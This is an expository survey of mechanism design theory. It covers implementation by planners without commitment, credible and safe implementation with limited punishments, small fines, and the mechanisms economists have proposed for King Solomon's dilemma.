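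The planner gains here because her response to the report "state 1" depends on when the agents send it. She picks division 1 if they send it only when it is true, and the compromise if they always send it. Written rules have to assign the same outcome to that report in both cases.

### What should she believe after a surprise?

With more than two states, the test becomes uncertain. The paper's third example has three equally likely states and three informed agents. Only the first agent's preferences matter. The planner's best response is *d* if she rules out state 3 and thinks states 1 and 2 are equally likely.

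| | Agent, state 1 | Agent, state 2 | Agent, state 3 | Planner, state 1 | Planner, state 2 | Planner, state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | *a* | *b* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| Second | *d* | *d* | *a* | *d* | *d* | *d* |
| Third | *c* | *c* | *c* | *c* | *c* | *b* |
| Worst | *b* | *a* | *d* | *b* | *a* | *a* |

Suppose first that all three agents say "1 or 2" in states 1 and 2, and "3" in state 3. The planner picks *d* after "1 or 2" and *c* after "3". In state 2, the first agent can object that the state is 2 and ask for *b*. The planner should believe him, because the other agents' reports rule out state 3 and he prefers *b* to *d* in state 2 but not in state 1. This equilibrium therefore fails.

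Now suppose the other two agents reveal nothing, and only the first tells the planner whether the state is 3. The outcomes are the same as before. In state 2 he would again like to say that the state is 2 and get *b*. But nobody else has ruled out state 3, where *b* is his favourite outcome, so he would make the same claim there, and his objection is no longer reliable.

He could try the vaguer claim that the state is "2 or 3". If the planner responded with *b*, he would gain in those two states and lose in state 1, so the claim would be credible. But she would choose *b* only if she thought state 2 was likely enough. If she thought state 3 was much more likely, she would choose *c*, and in state 2 he would have done better to say nothing. Whether the claim is credible therefore depends on how likely she thinks each of the two states is after a message she did not expect to receive.

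Farrell's answer is to keep the original odds, which here means treating the two states as equally likely. Baliga and colleagues doubt that this is obviously right, and they also consider a stricter test, in which an objection counts only if it would be credible whatever odds the designer put on the states it names. Fewer objections pass this test, so it rules out fewer bad equilibria. For each version, they find a necessary and sufficient condition for implementation, which plays the role that monotonicity plays for a planner with commitment. Roughly, the condition requires that whenever the agents could hide some information in equilibrium and cause a wrong outcome, at least one of them has a reliable objection. *Perfect Bayesian implementation when the planner is a player* (Liu and Luo, 2010) later gave another full description of what a planner without commitment can implement.

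### Asking a second question

This planner's one commitment is to stop listening after the first round of messages. *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2006) studies what happens if she cannot keep herself from asking for more messages. One of its examples has a single informed sender and three equally likely states. The sender's payoff is listed first.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Action D |
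|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 4, 5 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 4, 5 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| State 3 | 3, −3 | 3, −3 | 1, 3 | −1, −1 |

If the receiver will listen only once, the sender can say "1 or 2" in states 1 and 2 and "3" in state 3. The receiver responds to "1 or 2" with D and to "3" with C, which gives her 11/3 on average. In state 3 the sender has no reason to lie, because D would give him −1.

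But once she has heard "1 or 2", she will want to know which. The sender would gladly tell her, since A in state 1 or B in state 2 would give both of them more than D. In state 3, however, he would expect her to ask, so he would say "1 or 2", then claim to be in state 1, and get 3 from action A instead of 1 from action C. She can therefore no longer believe the first answer and ends up choosing C in every state, which gives her only 3, less than she would get if she could promise not to ask.

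The receiver can also do better by asking further questions. In another of the paper's examples, she gets an average of 2 if she listens once, but if she is free to keep asking, she can learn the state exactly and get 5.

### A planner who keeps her commitment and also speaks

Baliga and Sjöström (1999), in *Interactive Implementation*, restore the planner's ability to commit. She is bound by published rules, which also let her send a message at the same time as the agents. She still does not know the state, but she can report how she thinks the agents are behaving.

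Each agent names a state, an outcome and a whole number. The planner announces what she thinks each agent says in each state, and she also names a number. The outcome depends on how these messages fit together:

- If she says that the agents are truthful and they all name the same state, she gets her favourite outcome for that state.
- If she says that they are truthful and one agent disagrees with the rest, he can get the outcome he asks for, but only from a set that would not tempt him if the others were honest. Otherwise the rules ignore him.
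- In all other cases the highest number wins. An agent who wins gets whatever he asks for. If the planner wins, the rules use her account of the agents' behaviour to work out which states their messages could have come from, and they select her best outcome for those states.

Suppose the agents always lie, saying "state 1" in state 2 and "state 2" in state 1. The planner reports this and names a high number, and the rules translate the lies back into the truth. If the agents instead say the same thing in every state, the planner reports that too, again with a high number, to get her preferred compromise. But that sets off an integer game, which has no stable result when preferences conflict, so the uninformative equilibrium disappears.

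This makes it possible to implement some rules that a silent planner cannot. The best-known is the *utilitarian* rule, which maximises the sum of everyone's utility. Suppose 66 loaves are to be divided among three people. The second and third each get utility √*x* from *x* loaves, and the first gets *k*√*x*, where *k* is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the state. The utilitarian division gives the first person 22 loaves if *k* is 1, 44 if it is 2, and 54 if it is 3, and the other two share the rest equally. Everyone wants as much bread as possible in every state, and doubling or tripling someone's utility doesn't change any choice he would make, even between gambles. In a game played only by these three people, any equilibrium in one state is therefore an equilibrium in all of them. Maskin and Sjöström explain the result by the fact that only the planner's preferences over divisions change with the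 state.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that, if the ideal division gives everyone some of each good, the method works for the utilitarian rule for *generic* prior beliefs, meaning almost all probabilities that the planner might put on the states. It can fail in the exceptional cases, such as when the three values of *k* are equally likely. The average is then 2, so the best division for a planner who knows nothing more gives the first person 44 loaves, which is also the right division when *k* is 2. If everyone always says that *k* is 2, the bad equilibrium survives because the planner already has her best compromise and no reason to report that the agents are hiding something.

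If the probabilities are instead 30, 30 and 40 per cent, the average is 2.1 and her best compromise gives the first person about 45.4 loaves. She now has a reason to report the agents, which eliminates the bad equilibrium. But the extra 1.4 loaves raise the expected sum of utilities by less than a tenth of 1 per cent. The theorem assumes that she will act on any gain, however small. If she ignored this one, the bad equilibrium would remain.

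The difficulty is not rare for an *egalitarian* planner, who maximises the utility of the worst-off person, because her best compromise is often exactly the right division for one particular state. Baliga and Sjöström consider two states that are identical except that one person's utility is multiplied by a constant in one of them. Under their assumptions, with three people and a constant of 2, she fails whenever the state with the lower utility is either more likely than the other or less than a quarter as likely.

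Baliga and Sjöström suggest that a judge could act as the planner in a contract dispute. Money that a seller has already spent preparing for a sale does not change what either party wants by the time they reach court, so rules based only on their reports cannot take it into account. A judge may still care about it for reasons of fairness, and her own message could make the outcome depend on it. *Two-agent interactive implementation* (Tsugawa, 2021) extends the theory from three or more informed agents to two, the usual number in a lawsuit.

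None of this helps a planner whose threats nobody believes. The number contest may give one person all 66 loaves, which no utilitarian would want, and Baliga and Sjöström explicitly assume that the planner is irrevocably committed to the rules.

### Does the planner know too much?

Both models assume that the planner knows which equilibrium the agents are playing. She cannot see the state, but she knows what each agent would say in every state. The gain from discretion in the second example depends entirely on this knowledge. If she wrongly took "state 1" at face value, she would pick division 1 in state 2, and Carla would not object because she would gain from it.

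Baliga and Sjöström accept that some readers will find the assumption too strong, but they reply that in any equilibrium each player has correct beliefs about the others' strategies. They know of no good reason to treat the planner as an exception, since the usual justifications for equilibrium apply to her too. For example, all the players might meet beforehand to agree on their strategies, and an equilibrium is an agreement that none of them would want to break. The agents might also use such a meeting to conspire against her, but Baliga and Sjöström report that when the problem is to divide goods, this possibility adds only the requirement that the division be efficient.

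Baliga and Sjöström also distinguish between a planner knowing which equilibrium will be played and choosing it. They find it implausible that she could choose. If she could, she would have no problem to solve, because rules that ignore a lone dissenter always have a good equilibrium, though they have bad ones too.

Their reply is fair as a point of consistency, since the agents are also assumed to know one another's strategies, but it is less persuasive as a description of a real planner. The agents know the state and may know each other well, whereas the planner has to know what they would say in states that have not occurred. A judge who hears many similar cases could learn this if the truth usually came out afterwards, but Solomon had only one dispute to settle, between two women he had apparently never met.

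## Can punishments be confined to outcomes the designer would accept?

A planner without fixed rules makes no idle threats, but she has to know what everyone would say in every state. A designer who knows less could keep fixed rules but include only punishments she would accept. Sometimes these work as well as harsher ones. For example, the energy authority didn't need the reactor as a punishment, because it could supply coal whenever Alice and Bob disagree.

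| | Bob says "state 1" | Bob says "state 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice says "state 1" | oil | coal |
| Alice says "state 2" | coal | gas |

In state 1, Bob prefers oil to coal and coal to gas, so he does best to say "state 1" whatever Alice says. Alice prefers oil to coal, so she says "state 1" too. In state 2, Alice prefers gas to coal and coal to oil, so she says "state 2" whatever Bob says, and Bob says it too because he prefers gas to coal. The authority gets the fuel it wants in both states. If one consumer lies, both get coal, which is their third choice but not their last.

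Whether other designers can do the same depends on which outcomes they count as tolerable. Economists have drawn that line in different places.

### Only outcomes that the rule selects in some state

Corchon, Chakravorti and Wilkie (1993), in *Credible Implementation*, a paper that first circulated in 1992 and reached a journal in 2006, proposed a simple test. A mechanism may use an outcome only if the social choice rule *F* selects it in at least one state:

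> permitted outcomes = { *a* : *a* ∈ *F*(θ) for at least one state θ }

Corchón later explained that it is hard to believe a planner would choose something she never intends to bring about. Baliga and colleagues describe the person who runs such a mechanism as a benevolent but "mindless" keeper. She does not work out the participants' strategies or infer anything from their reports, and only has to keep to outcomes she would accept.

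The test is easy to apply but can be too strict. It rules out coal along with the reactor and leaves the energy authority with only oil and gas. Alice always prefers gas to oil and Bob always prefers oil to gas, so the authority would learn nothing from their reports. Solomon has the same problem because his list contains only "give the child to Ann" and "give the child to Beth".

Corchon and colleagues found that few rules pass this test in economies where people trade goods. A designer can credibly implement a non-dictatorial version of the Pareto rule, which requires only that the division be efficient, meaning that no other division would make someone better off and nobody worse off. But she cannot credibly implement any efficient rule that is also individually rational, meaning that nobody ends up worse off than with the goods he started with. She also cannot credibly implement any fair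 rule, where fair usually means that the division is efficient and nobody would prefer someone else's share. These negative results hold even under a weaker credibility requirement.

A rule that requires only efficiency selects many lopsided divisions, which can serve as punishments, while a more demanding rule excludes them. Corchón adds that a rule that is monotonic when the designer may use any outcome can stop being monotonic when she may use only outcomes she would accept. This can happen to the constrained Walrasian rule, a version of the rule that selects the divisions a competitive market would produce.

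The main implication, according to Corchon and colleagues, is a paradox: a designer can do worse because she has "too much" information. Each state that she can rule out may take an outcome off her list. Suppose the energy authority thinks there may be a third state, in which Alice ranks the fuels as she does in state 2 and Bob ranks them as he does in state 1. Both then rank the reactor first, and the authority wants to build it. The reactor is now on the list, and these rules work:

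| | Bob says "state 1" | Bob says "state 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice says "state 1" | oil | gas |
| Alice says "state 2" | reactor | gas |

In states 1 and 2, the only equilibrium is for both to tell the truth. In state 3, Alice says "state 2", Bob says "state 1", and they get the reactor. The threat of the reactor is credible, since in equilibrium those two reports come only from consumers who want one. If the authority then learns that state 3 is impossible, it must remove the reactor from the list of acceptable outcomes, and it cannot achieve its goal with only oil and gas.

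Corchón concedes that many other lists would be reasonable. A single list for all states is also crude, because an outcome that is right in one state may be disastrous in another.

### Outcomes that are acceptable in the true state

Gavan and Penta (2025), in *Safe implementation*, let the designer draw the line herself, separately for each state. Besides the outcomes she wants in state θ, she names a larger set *A*(θ) of outcomes that she would accept there. They call *A* the *acceptability correspondence*. She also chooses a number *k*, the number of participants whose departures from equilibrium she wants to guard against. A mechanism safely implements her rule if it fully implements it and also meets this condition:

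> for every state θ and every equilibrium in θ, if at most *k* participants change their messages, the outcome is still in *A*(θ).

If the authority accepts any fuel that is nobody's last choice, the coal mechanism is safe for *k* = 1 but not for *k* = 2. The acceptable fuels are then oil and coal in state 1, and gas and coal in state 2. If one consumer lies or makes a mistake, the outcome is coal, which is acceptable in both states. If both consumers do so in state 1, the outcome is gas, which is Bob's last choice in that state.

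*A*(θ) may contain the punishments that the designer could credibly threaten in state θ, those that the law allows, or those that are physically possible. It may also reflect her fear that people will make mistakes or that she has misjudged what they want.

The designer does not know the state, so she does not know which punishments are acceptable. She cannot wait to learn the state before choosing them, because she needs the punishments to make people reveal it.

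### Three firms and a bankruptcy

Gavan and Penta illustrate this with a competition authority and three firms, each of which has a monopoly in its own country. Firms 1 and 2 could operate anywhere. Firm 3 is deep in debt and can operate only at home. The authority can choose among three outcomes:

- *a*: leave everything as it is.
- *b*: open all the markets to competition.
- *c*: let firm 3 go bankrupt, and give half its market and half its debt to each of the others.

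Demand in country 3 is low, medium or high. The firms know which, but the authority does not. An earlier version of the paper, *Safe Implementation* (Gavan and Penta, 2023), explains the rankings.

| | Low (L) | Medium (M) | High (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms 1 and 2 | *a*, *b*, *c* | *b*, *a*, *c* | *c*, *a*, *b* |
| Firm 3 | *a*, *c*, *b* | *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *b*, *c* |

When demand is low, firms 1 and 2 would not give up their own monopolies to enter country 3. When demand is medium, they would give them up, but not if they also had to take on the debt. When demand is high, half the market is worth taking on half the debt.

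The authority wants *a* in state L and *b* in states M and H. With free use of bankruptcy, it can have this. If the firms falsely report L in state H, firm 1 can object and ask for *c*, which it prefers to *a* in H but not in L. (Maskin's no-veto condition fails in H, where two of the three firms rank *c* first and the authority does not want it. The canonical mechanism still works, because firm 3 would upset any outcome in which it goes bankrupt.)

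Now suppose bankruptcy is acceptable only in state H. In L and M it is the worst outcome for most of the firms, and governments might refuse to support it. The authority can then no longer get what it wants, even if it guards against only one deviating firm. If one firm changes its message in an equilibrium that produces *a* in state L, the outcome must still be acceptable in L, so it must be *a* or *b*. In state H, all three firms prefer *a* to *b*, so none of them would gain by making such a change. The same messages are therefore an equilibrium in H and produce *a*, although the authority wants *b*.

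The authority can use bankruptcy in state H, but this does not help it deter a false report of low demand. It would have to attach the bankruptcy to messages one step away from an honest report of low demand, so a firm could cause bankruptcy in state L by mistake.

The authority has to settle for *a* in state H as well, so it opens the markets less often. It can do this simply by letting firm 1 choose between *a* and *b*, since firm 1 prefers *b* only in state M. This mechanism doesn't use bankruptcy in any state.

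### Comonotonicity and safe no-veto

The argument about the three firms works in general. As before, let *L*ᵢ(*x*, θ) be the outcomes that participant *i* likes no better than *x* in state θ. Gavan and Penta's condition, *comonotonicity*, concerns pairs of states in which

> *x* ∈ *F*(θ), and *L*ᵢ(*x*, θ) ∩ *A*(θ) ⊆ *L*ᵢ(*x*, θ′) for every *i*.

In words, the designer wants *x* in θ, and in θ′ it has not fallen in anyone's ranking relative to the outcomes that are *acceptable in* θ. For a rule that selects one outcome per state, comonotonicity requires two things of every such pair:

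> (i) *x* ∈ *F*(θ′), and (ii) *A*(θ) ⊆ *A*(θ′).

Part (i) is Maskin monotonicity with fewer outcomes available to the whistle-blower. If the designer accepts fewer outcomes, her choice can vary less with the state. In the example, *a* does not fall relative to *b* between L and H, so she must choose *a* in both states.

Part (ii) restricts which outcomes can count as acceptable. If nobody has a reason in θ′ to abandon the messages they sent in θ, those messages remain an equilibrium, and the same mistakes lead to the same outcomes. The designer must therefore accept in θ′ the outcomes she relied on in θ. Part (i) is always necessary, but part (ii) is necessary only if *A* is as strict as it can be, meaning that she could not safely implement her rule if any outcome were removed from *A*. For rules that allow several outcomes in a state, Gavan and Penta distinguish a weaker version of comonotonicity,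 which is necessary, from a stronger one, which helps guarantee safe implementation.

That guarantee also requires *safe no-veto*. Suppose that in some state θ, all the participants, or all but one, would pick the same outcome *x* from the set that is acceptable in some state θ′. Safe no-veto then requires the designer to want *x* in θ and to accept every possible outcome in θ. This is a strong requirement, but it holds automatically when participants' interests conflict enough to prevent such agreement, as they usually do when dividing goods. With at least three participants, strong comonotonicity and safe no-veto ensure that a safe mechanism exists for any *k* below half the number of participants. If the designer can use lotteries, she can replace safe no-veto with mild technical conditions, but *k* must then be slightly smaller.

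The mechanism in the proof is a milder version of the canonical one. If at most *k* people dissent from an otherwise unanimous report, they can obtain only outcomes that are acceptable in the state the others name. Because *k* is less than half, the honest majority still identifies that state. But if more than *k* people dissent, an integer game begins, and the winner may take anything that is acceptable in *some* state, even if it is unacceptable in the true one. Harsh outcomes are therefore still possible, though only further from equilibrium. The designer still needs participants to believe she would carry them out, because the integer game eliminates some of the unwanted equilibria.

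The designer also may not choose an outcome just because she finds it acceptable. After two conflicting reports, the energy authority might tolerate coal but still prefer to guess between oil and gas, in which case the threat of coal would deter nobody. Safe implementation is therefore better suited to a designer who will keep her word as long as the outcome is acceptable than to one who reconsiders everything after the reports.

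Chopra, Gavan and Penta extend the theory to equilibria in which participants choose their messages at random. They find that a condition called Set-Comonotonicity is necessary and, under mild restrictions, almost sufficient.

### Economies where safety is cheap

The acceptable set cannot contain only the outcome the designer wants. If it did in some state, no participant could change the outcome there by changing his message. The equilibrium in that state would then be an equilibrium in every state, and the designer would always get the same outcome. Rules that allow several outcomes in a state can avoid this problem. Gavan and Penta give an example with four people in which the designer accepts only the outcomes that at least half of them rank first.

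But the designer can often come very close. Suppose people want more of two goods, bread and apples. Preferences are *single-crossing* if we can order each person's possible types by how much bread they would give up for an apple. Say that a low type would give up one loaf and a high type two. If everyone falsely reports that Carla is a low type, she can object by asking for 0.01 more apples in exchange for 0.015 loaves. A high type gains from this trade and a low type loses, so the request is evidence that she is a high type, although the trade hardly changes the division.

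Gavan and Penta prove that in such economies, with at least three people, a designer can safely implement any single-valued rule for any *k* below half, as long as she accepts all divisions within some distance, however small, of the wanted one. The wanted division must lie strictly inside the set of feasible divisions, so that small changes are possible in every direction. The result also assumes that people respond to even the smallest gain, but someone in Carla's position might not bother to object over a hundredth of an apple.

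Such small trades are possible because bread and apples are divisible. A designer with a single indivisible object must use a coarser punishment, such as giving it to nobody. Gavan and Penta show that, with three or more participants, she can safely assign the object to the person who values it most, again for any *k* below half. If the others all name the wrong person, a participant can object, and nobody gets the object. This works because they assume, following the economist Kfir Eliaz, that people who do not get the object would most like it to go to the person who values it most, and would rather it went to nobody than to anyone else. The designer must also always accept leaving the object unassigned, and she must accept at least one recipient besides the person who values it most.

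The mechanism relies heavily on participants preferring waste to a wrong winner. This preference makes every participant willing to challenge a false report but not a true one. Losers of an ordinary auction may not share it, since they may not care who wins.

### Preferences too varied for safety

The positive results rely on restrictions on what people may want. Gavan and Penta call the set of states *rich* if it includes every possible combination of strict rankings, so the designer can rule none of them out in advance. If the set is rich, even modest guarantees can be impossible.

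Suppose the designer promises that nobody will get their last choice, even after a deviation. If there are at least as many participants as outcomes, there is a state in which every outcome is somebody's last choice. With three people and three outcomes, for example, each person may rank a different outcome last. In such a state, every outcome breaks the promise, including the one the designer wants. This is true under any theory of behaviour because it does not depend on what the participants do. The promise is therefore too broad, and we learn little about punishments from its failure.

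Suppose preferences are rich and a rule selects a single outcome in each state, with each possible outcome selected in at least one state. The designer can then implement the rule safely in Nash equilibrium only if she accepts every outcome in every state. To see why, suppose she wants *z* in some state and refuses to accept *x* there. Because preferences are rich, there is another state in which everyone ranks *x* first and *z* second. In this new state, everyone ranks *z* above every other outcome she accepted in the first state, so part (i) of comonotonicity requires her to choose *z*. But there is also a state in which she wants *x*, and *x* ranks no lower for anyone in the new state than it does there, so she must also choose *x*, which is impossible because the rule selects only one outcome.

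An older theorem of Muller and Satterthwaite shows that, with three or more outcomes, every such rule always gives the same person his first choice. The designer can implement such a rule by asking that person to name an outcome, but any outcome can result if he misspeaks.

### Participants who expect mistakes

Eliaz's *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (2002) had already studied what happens if some participants fail to play their best strategies. It requires the outcome to remain one the rule prescribes even if up to *k* people deviate, which is the strictest possible safety requirement. But it also changes the definition of equilibrium, so that each participant's message must be his best one both when everyone else plays as expected and when up to *k* of the others deviate.

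This stronger definition makes some rules easier to implement, because unwanted equilibria may also fail to meet it. Gavan and Penta construct a mechanism with three participants that has an unwanted Nash equilibrium. If one participant made a mistake in that equilibrium, another would regret his own message, so it does not count as an equilibrium under Eliaz's definition. The mechanism therefore implements the rule in Eliaz's sense, although no mechanism can implement it in Nash equilibrium. Under his definition, a designer may even succeed when she guards against more faulty participants and fail when she guards against fewer, whereas under safe implementation a larger *k* can only make her task harder. She can also implement some rules safely but not in Eliaz's sense, so neither notion implies the other.

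Corchón reports that no veto power and a strengthened form of monotonicity suffice for Eliaz's notion when the number of faulty participants is less than *n*/2 − 1. The choice between the approaches depends on who worries about mistakes. In Eliaz's model the participants do, so they choose messages that will not hurt them if others make mistakes. In Gavan and Penta's model only the designer worries, and each participant confidently expects the others to follow the equilibrium, which is slightly odd if mistakes are common enough to plan for.

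### How small can a fine be?

Money makes it easier to scale a punishment down. An ordinary fine has to exceed what a liar would gain, but in the early 1990s the economists Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima found that splitting the decision into pieces allows a much smaller fine.

Suppose a lie could gain someone at most 100. The designer asks everyone to report the state 1,000 times, and each round of reports controls one thousandth of the probability with which she selects the outcome, so a lie in a single round gains at most 0.1. She also collects separate reference reports, which decide the outcome with a small probability and in a way that makes honesty best. Anyone among the first to contradict the reference reports pays a fine of 0.2. A lie in round one would therefore lose more than it gains, so nobody lies in that round. Anyone who lied in round two would then be among the first,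 so nobody lies in that round either, and the same reasoning applies through all 1,000 rounds.

The fine is small enough for almost any designer to impose, but the assumptions are demanding. Participants have to follow a very long chain of reasoning. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, note that the original 1992 version relies heavily on expected utility, under which a one-in-a-thousand chance of a prize is worth exactly a thousandth as much as the prize. The designer must also choose at random, with a small probability of drawing a very inefficient or unfair outcome. She then has to carry it out even though nobody has lied, so part of the credibility problem returns. Results of this kind are also much weaker when there are only two participants. A 1994 version avoids the random outcomes, but it needs participants to discard strategies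 that are never better than another and only sometimes worse, which is a less reliable prediction of behaviour.

Kartik and colleagues replace the long chain with the assumption that at least one participant slightly prefers to tell the truth when his report makes no difference to what he gets. In the earlier sale of a good worth either 14 or 10, the buyer could name the value and pay that price. The seller would also name the value, but his report would never change what he receives. If the two reports differed, the buyer would pay a fine of 5 to an outsider. The table shows what happens if the good is worth 14, where ε is the seller's small satisfaction from being honest.

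| Reports when the value is 14 | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 14, seller 14 | 0 | 14 + ε |
| Buyer 14, seller 10 | −5 | 14 |
| Buyer 10, seller 14 | −1 | 10 + ε |
| Buyer 10, seller 10 | 4 | 10 |

The seller gets ε more by telling the truth, whatever the buyer says. The buyer expects this and also tells the truth, since 0 is better than −1. This reasoning takes only two steps and also works if the value is 10. Kartik and colleagues note that slight doubts about the state do not create unwanted outcomes here, although they can in Moore and Repullo's mechanism.

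The method needs *separable punishment*, which means that the designer can hurt one participant without affecting the honest one. Fines make this easy. In an economy without money, one example is to take away everything that one person would have received and leave the others' shares alone, which few designers would want to do. Even when the preference for honesty is tiny, the punishment must be larger than the gain from lying. The buyer can gain 4 by lying, so the fine must exceed 4, and the designer has to know roughly how large that gain is.

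The seller's incentive to report honestly is also easy to outweigh. If he could convince the buyer that he would always report 14, then even when the good was worth only 10, the buyer would report 14 too, overpaying by 4 to avoid the fine of 5. The seller would gain 4 and give up only ε. A larger fine would not help, because it would make the buyer more willing to agree. The model rules this out by assuming that the seller cannot commit to a report in advance.

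According to Kartik and colleagues, Matsushima (2008) combined small fines with a preference for honesty. That version again selects outcomes at random and needs at least three participants, so it would not help a court with one buyer and one seller.

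## How can payments settle Solomon's dispute without a threat to the child?

A court with two parties, such as Solomon's, can still use money. If the mother would pay more for the child than the impostor would, Solomon can replace the threat to the child with charges that only the mother would risk.

Perry and Reny, in *A General Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma*, state the general problem of giving an object, at no cost, to the person who values it most when the claimants know who that is but the designer does not. Bag and Sabourian (2004), in *Distributing Awards Efficiently*, suggest research grants and commercial licences as modern examples.

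An ordinary auction would give the child to his mother but make her pay for him. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and each bidder does best to bid what the object is worth to her. Suppose the child is worth 100 to the mother and 40 to the impostor, and each woman gets 0 if the other has him. The mother would win and pay 40. Solomon wants rules under which the threat of a charge deters false claims and nobody actually pays.

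### Two questions and a price

Glazer and Ma (1989), in *Efficient allocation of a "prize"*, were the first to propose such rules. In the simplest version, Solomon knows the numbers 100 and 40 but not which woman has which. He picks a price between them, say 70, and a small fine, say 10. Ponti (2000), in *Splitting the Baby in Two*, sets out the moves:

1. Solomon asks one woman whose child it is. If she says "hers", the other woman gets him for nothing.
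2. If she says "mine", he asks the other woman. If the second woman says "hers", the first gets the child for nothing. If she also says "mine", she gets the child and pays 70, and the first woman pays 10.

The table gives the mother's payoff first.

| What they say | Impostor speaks first | Mother speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| First woman says "hers" | 100, 0 | 0, 40 |
| First says "mine", second says "hers" | 0, 40 | 100, 0 |
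| Both say "mine" | 30, −10 | −10, −30 |

Suppose the impostor speaks first and claims the child. The mother can yield and get 0, or pay 70 for a child worth 100 to her and gain 30, so she claims him too. The impostor foresees this and knows that her own claim would cost her 10, so she says the child is the mother's.

Now suppose the mother speaks first. If she claims the child, the impostor would have to pay 70 for something worth 40 to her, so the impostor yields. The mother foresees this and claims him. Whichever woman speaks first, the mother gets her son and nobody pays.

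The fine can be tiny, but Solomon cannot drop it. Without it, an impostor who spoke first would get 0 whether she claimed or yielded. She might then claim, and the mother would have to pay 70.

The impostor can still make a non-credible threat. If the mother speaks first and believes that the impostor will claim the child at any price, she does better to yield and get 0 than to lose 10. The impostor's threat and the mother's yielding form a Nash equilibrium, but subgame perfection rules it out because the impostor would lose 30 by carrying out the threat. Ponti doubts that real people always recognize that such threats are empty, and shows that the bad equilibrium can persist in a model where people gradually shift towards whatever has paid better, if impostors carry out the threat often enough in the early rounds.

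In Ponti's remedy, Solomon draws lots if both women claim the child. The winner gets the child and pays 70, while the loser pays nothing. With even odds, the mother expects to gain 15 from a double claim and the impostor expects to lose 15. The mother now does better by claiming the child, whatever the impostor does, so no threat can deter her.

Glazer and Ma's rules still require some commitment from Solomon. If both women claim the child, he should conclude that the second speaker is the mother, since only the mother gains by paying 70. He would be glad to fine the other woman, but he would want to refund the mother. If the women expected a refund, the second speaker would claim the child whether or not she was the mother, the first speaker would yield to avoid the fine, and the child would go to whichever woman Solomon happened to ask second. He therefore has to be willing to keep 70 from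 a woman he believes to be the mother, which is far more credible than a threat to kill her son. Ponti's lottery requires more commitment, because half the time Solomon would have to give the child to the first speaker, who he has reason to think is the impostor.

### When Solomon does not know the values

To choose 70, Solomon had to know roughly what the child was worth to each woman. Glazer and Ma also had a version for when he does not know this but the women know each other's values. In this version, the women bid. In Bag and Sabourian's account, adapted here to two women, the second woman first names an entry fee. If she names zero, the first woman gets the child. Otherwise, the first woman claims the child or yields, and the second may challenge a claim. After a challenge, both pay the fee, the first woman makes a bid and pays it, and then the second does the same. The higher bid wins,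 and the second woman wins a tie.

Suppose the fee is 5. If the mother is second, she can match any bid worth making for the impostor, so the impostor bids nothing, and the mother also bids nothing and wins the tie. She ends up with 95 and the impostor with −5, so the impostor never claims. If the mother is first, she bids 40, which the impostor has no reason to match. She ends up with 55 and the impostor with −5, so the impostor never challenges.

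Bag and Sabourian found that the extension to three or more claimants may give the prize to the person who values it least. Everyone except the first claimant names a fee, the lowest fee applies, and a fee of zero gives the first claimant the prize. If two people name zero, neither can change the result alone. The two researchers fixed this by ignoring zeros unless everyone names zero, and by adding a charge for the winner of a challenge.

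In 1992 John Moore proposed a simpler version, which Ponti describes. If the first woman claims the child, the second must either yield or name a price. If she names a price, the first woman pays a fine and decides whether to match it. If the first woman matches the price, she pays it and gets the child, and the second woman pays a fine too. Otherwise the second woman gets the child at the price she named. A mother who speaks second can name 41, which the impostor will not match. An impostor who speaks second has no good price to name, because the mother would match anything below 100 and the child is worth only 40 to the impostor. Bag and Sabourian add that Moore also suggested rules with simultaneous reports, but criticised them for relying on an integer game.

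After an unexpected claim, Moore's rules make at least one woman pay for nothing and the other buy the child. Ponti argues that a penalty like this is unavoidable when Solomon does not know the higher of the two women's values for the child. The impostor has no reason to withdraw if losing the bidding is free, but a charge for losing lets her try to frighten the mother into withdrawing by threatening to bid more than she herself values the child.

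Perry and Reny dropped the assumption that the women know each other's exact values. Each knows only her own value and which of them has the higher one. Both bid, and the higher bidder may withdraw without paying and leave the child to the other woman. If she stays, she gets the child and both women pay the lower bid. An impostor who bids 50 against a mother's 100 therefore risks paying 50 and getting nothing. Although the rules are short, the women must reason through four rounds of discarding *weakly dominated* strategies, meaning strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. They also need suitable beliefs. For example, the impostor must be able to put some upper limit on the mother's value.

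### An auction if both yield, or if both claim

In two later designs, the women answer at the same time, and if only one claims the child, she gets him. The designs differ in what happens otherwise. Both assume that everyone knows a minimum amount by which the women's values for the child differ, and both use that amount as a fee. If the values differ by 60, a fee of 10 is enough.

In *A simple and general solution to King Solomon's problem* (Olszewski, 2003), Solomon holds the auction if both women *yield*. The higher bidder gets the child and pays the lower bid, but Solomon then pays each woman the other's bid, less the fee of 10. If both women claim the child, neither gets him.

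In the mechanism proposed in *The second-price auction solves King Solomon's dilemma* (Mihara, 2011), the women bid for the child if both *claim*. The auction is an ordinary second-price auction, except that each woman also pays the fee of 10. If both *yield*, neither gets the child.

The table shows the payoffs under each set of rules when both women bid their true values. The third number is what Solomon receives.

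| Mother | Impostor | Olszewski | Mihara |
|---|---|---|---|
| claims | claims | 0, 0, 0 | 50, −10, 60 |
| claims | yields | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 |
| yields | claims | 0, 40, 0 | 0, 40, 0 |
| yields | yields | 90, 90, −80 | 0, 0, 0 |

Under Olszewski's rules, the mother never does worse by claiming, and does better if the impostor yields. The impostor never does worse by yielding, and does better if the mother also yields, because the impostor then receives 90 instead of a child worth 40 to her. The mother therefore gets her son. But an impostor who expects the mother to claim gets 0 whether she claims or yields, so there is also a Nash equilibrium in which both women claim and get nothing. It is ruled out only by assuming that neither woman plays a weakly dominated strategy.

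Under Mihara's rules, the mother gains by claiming the child, whether or not the impostor does. The impostor expects this and yields, because she would lose 10 by claiming too. She has a stronger reason to yield than under Olszewski's rules, because a claim would cost her something.

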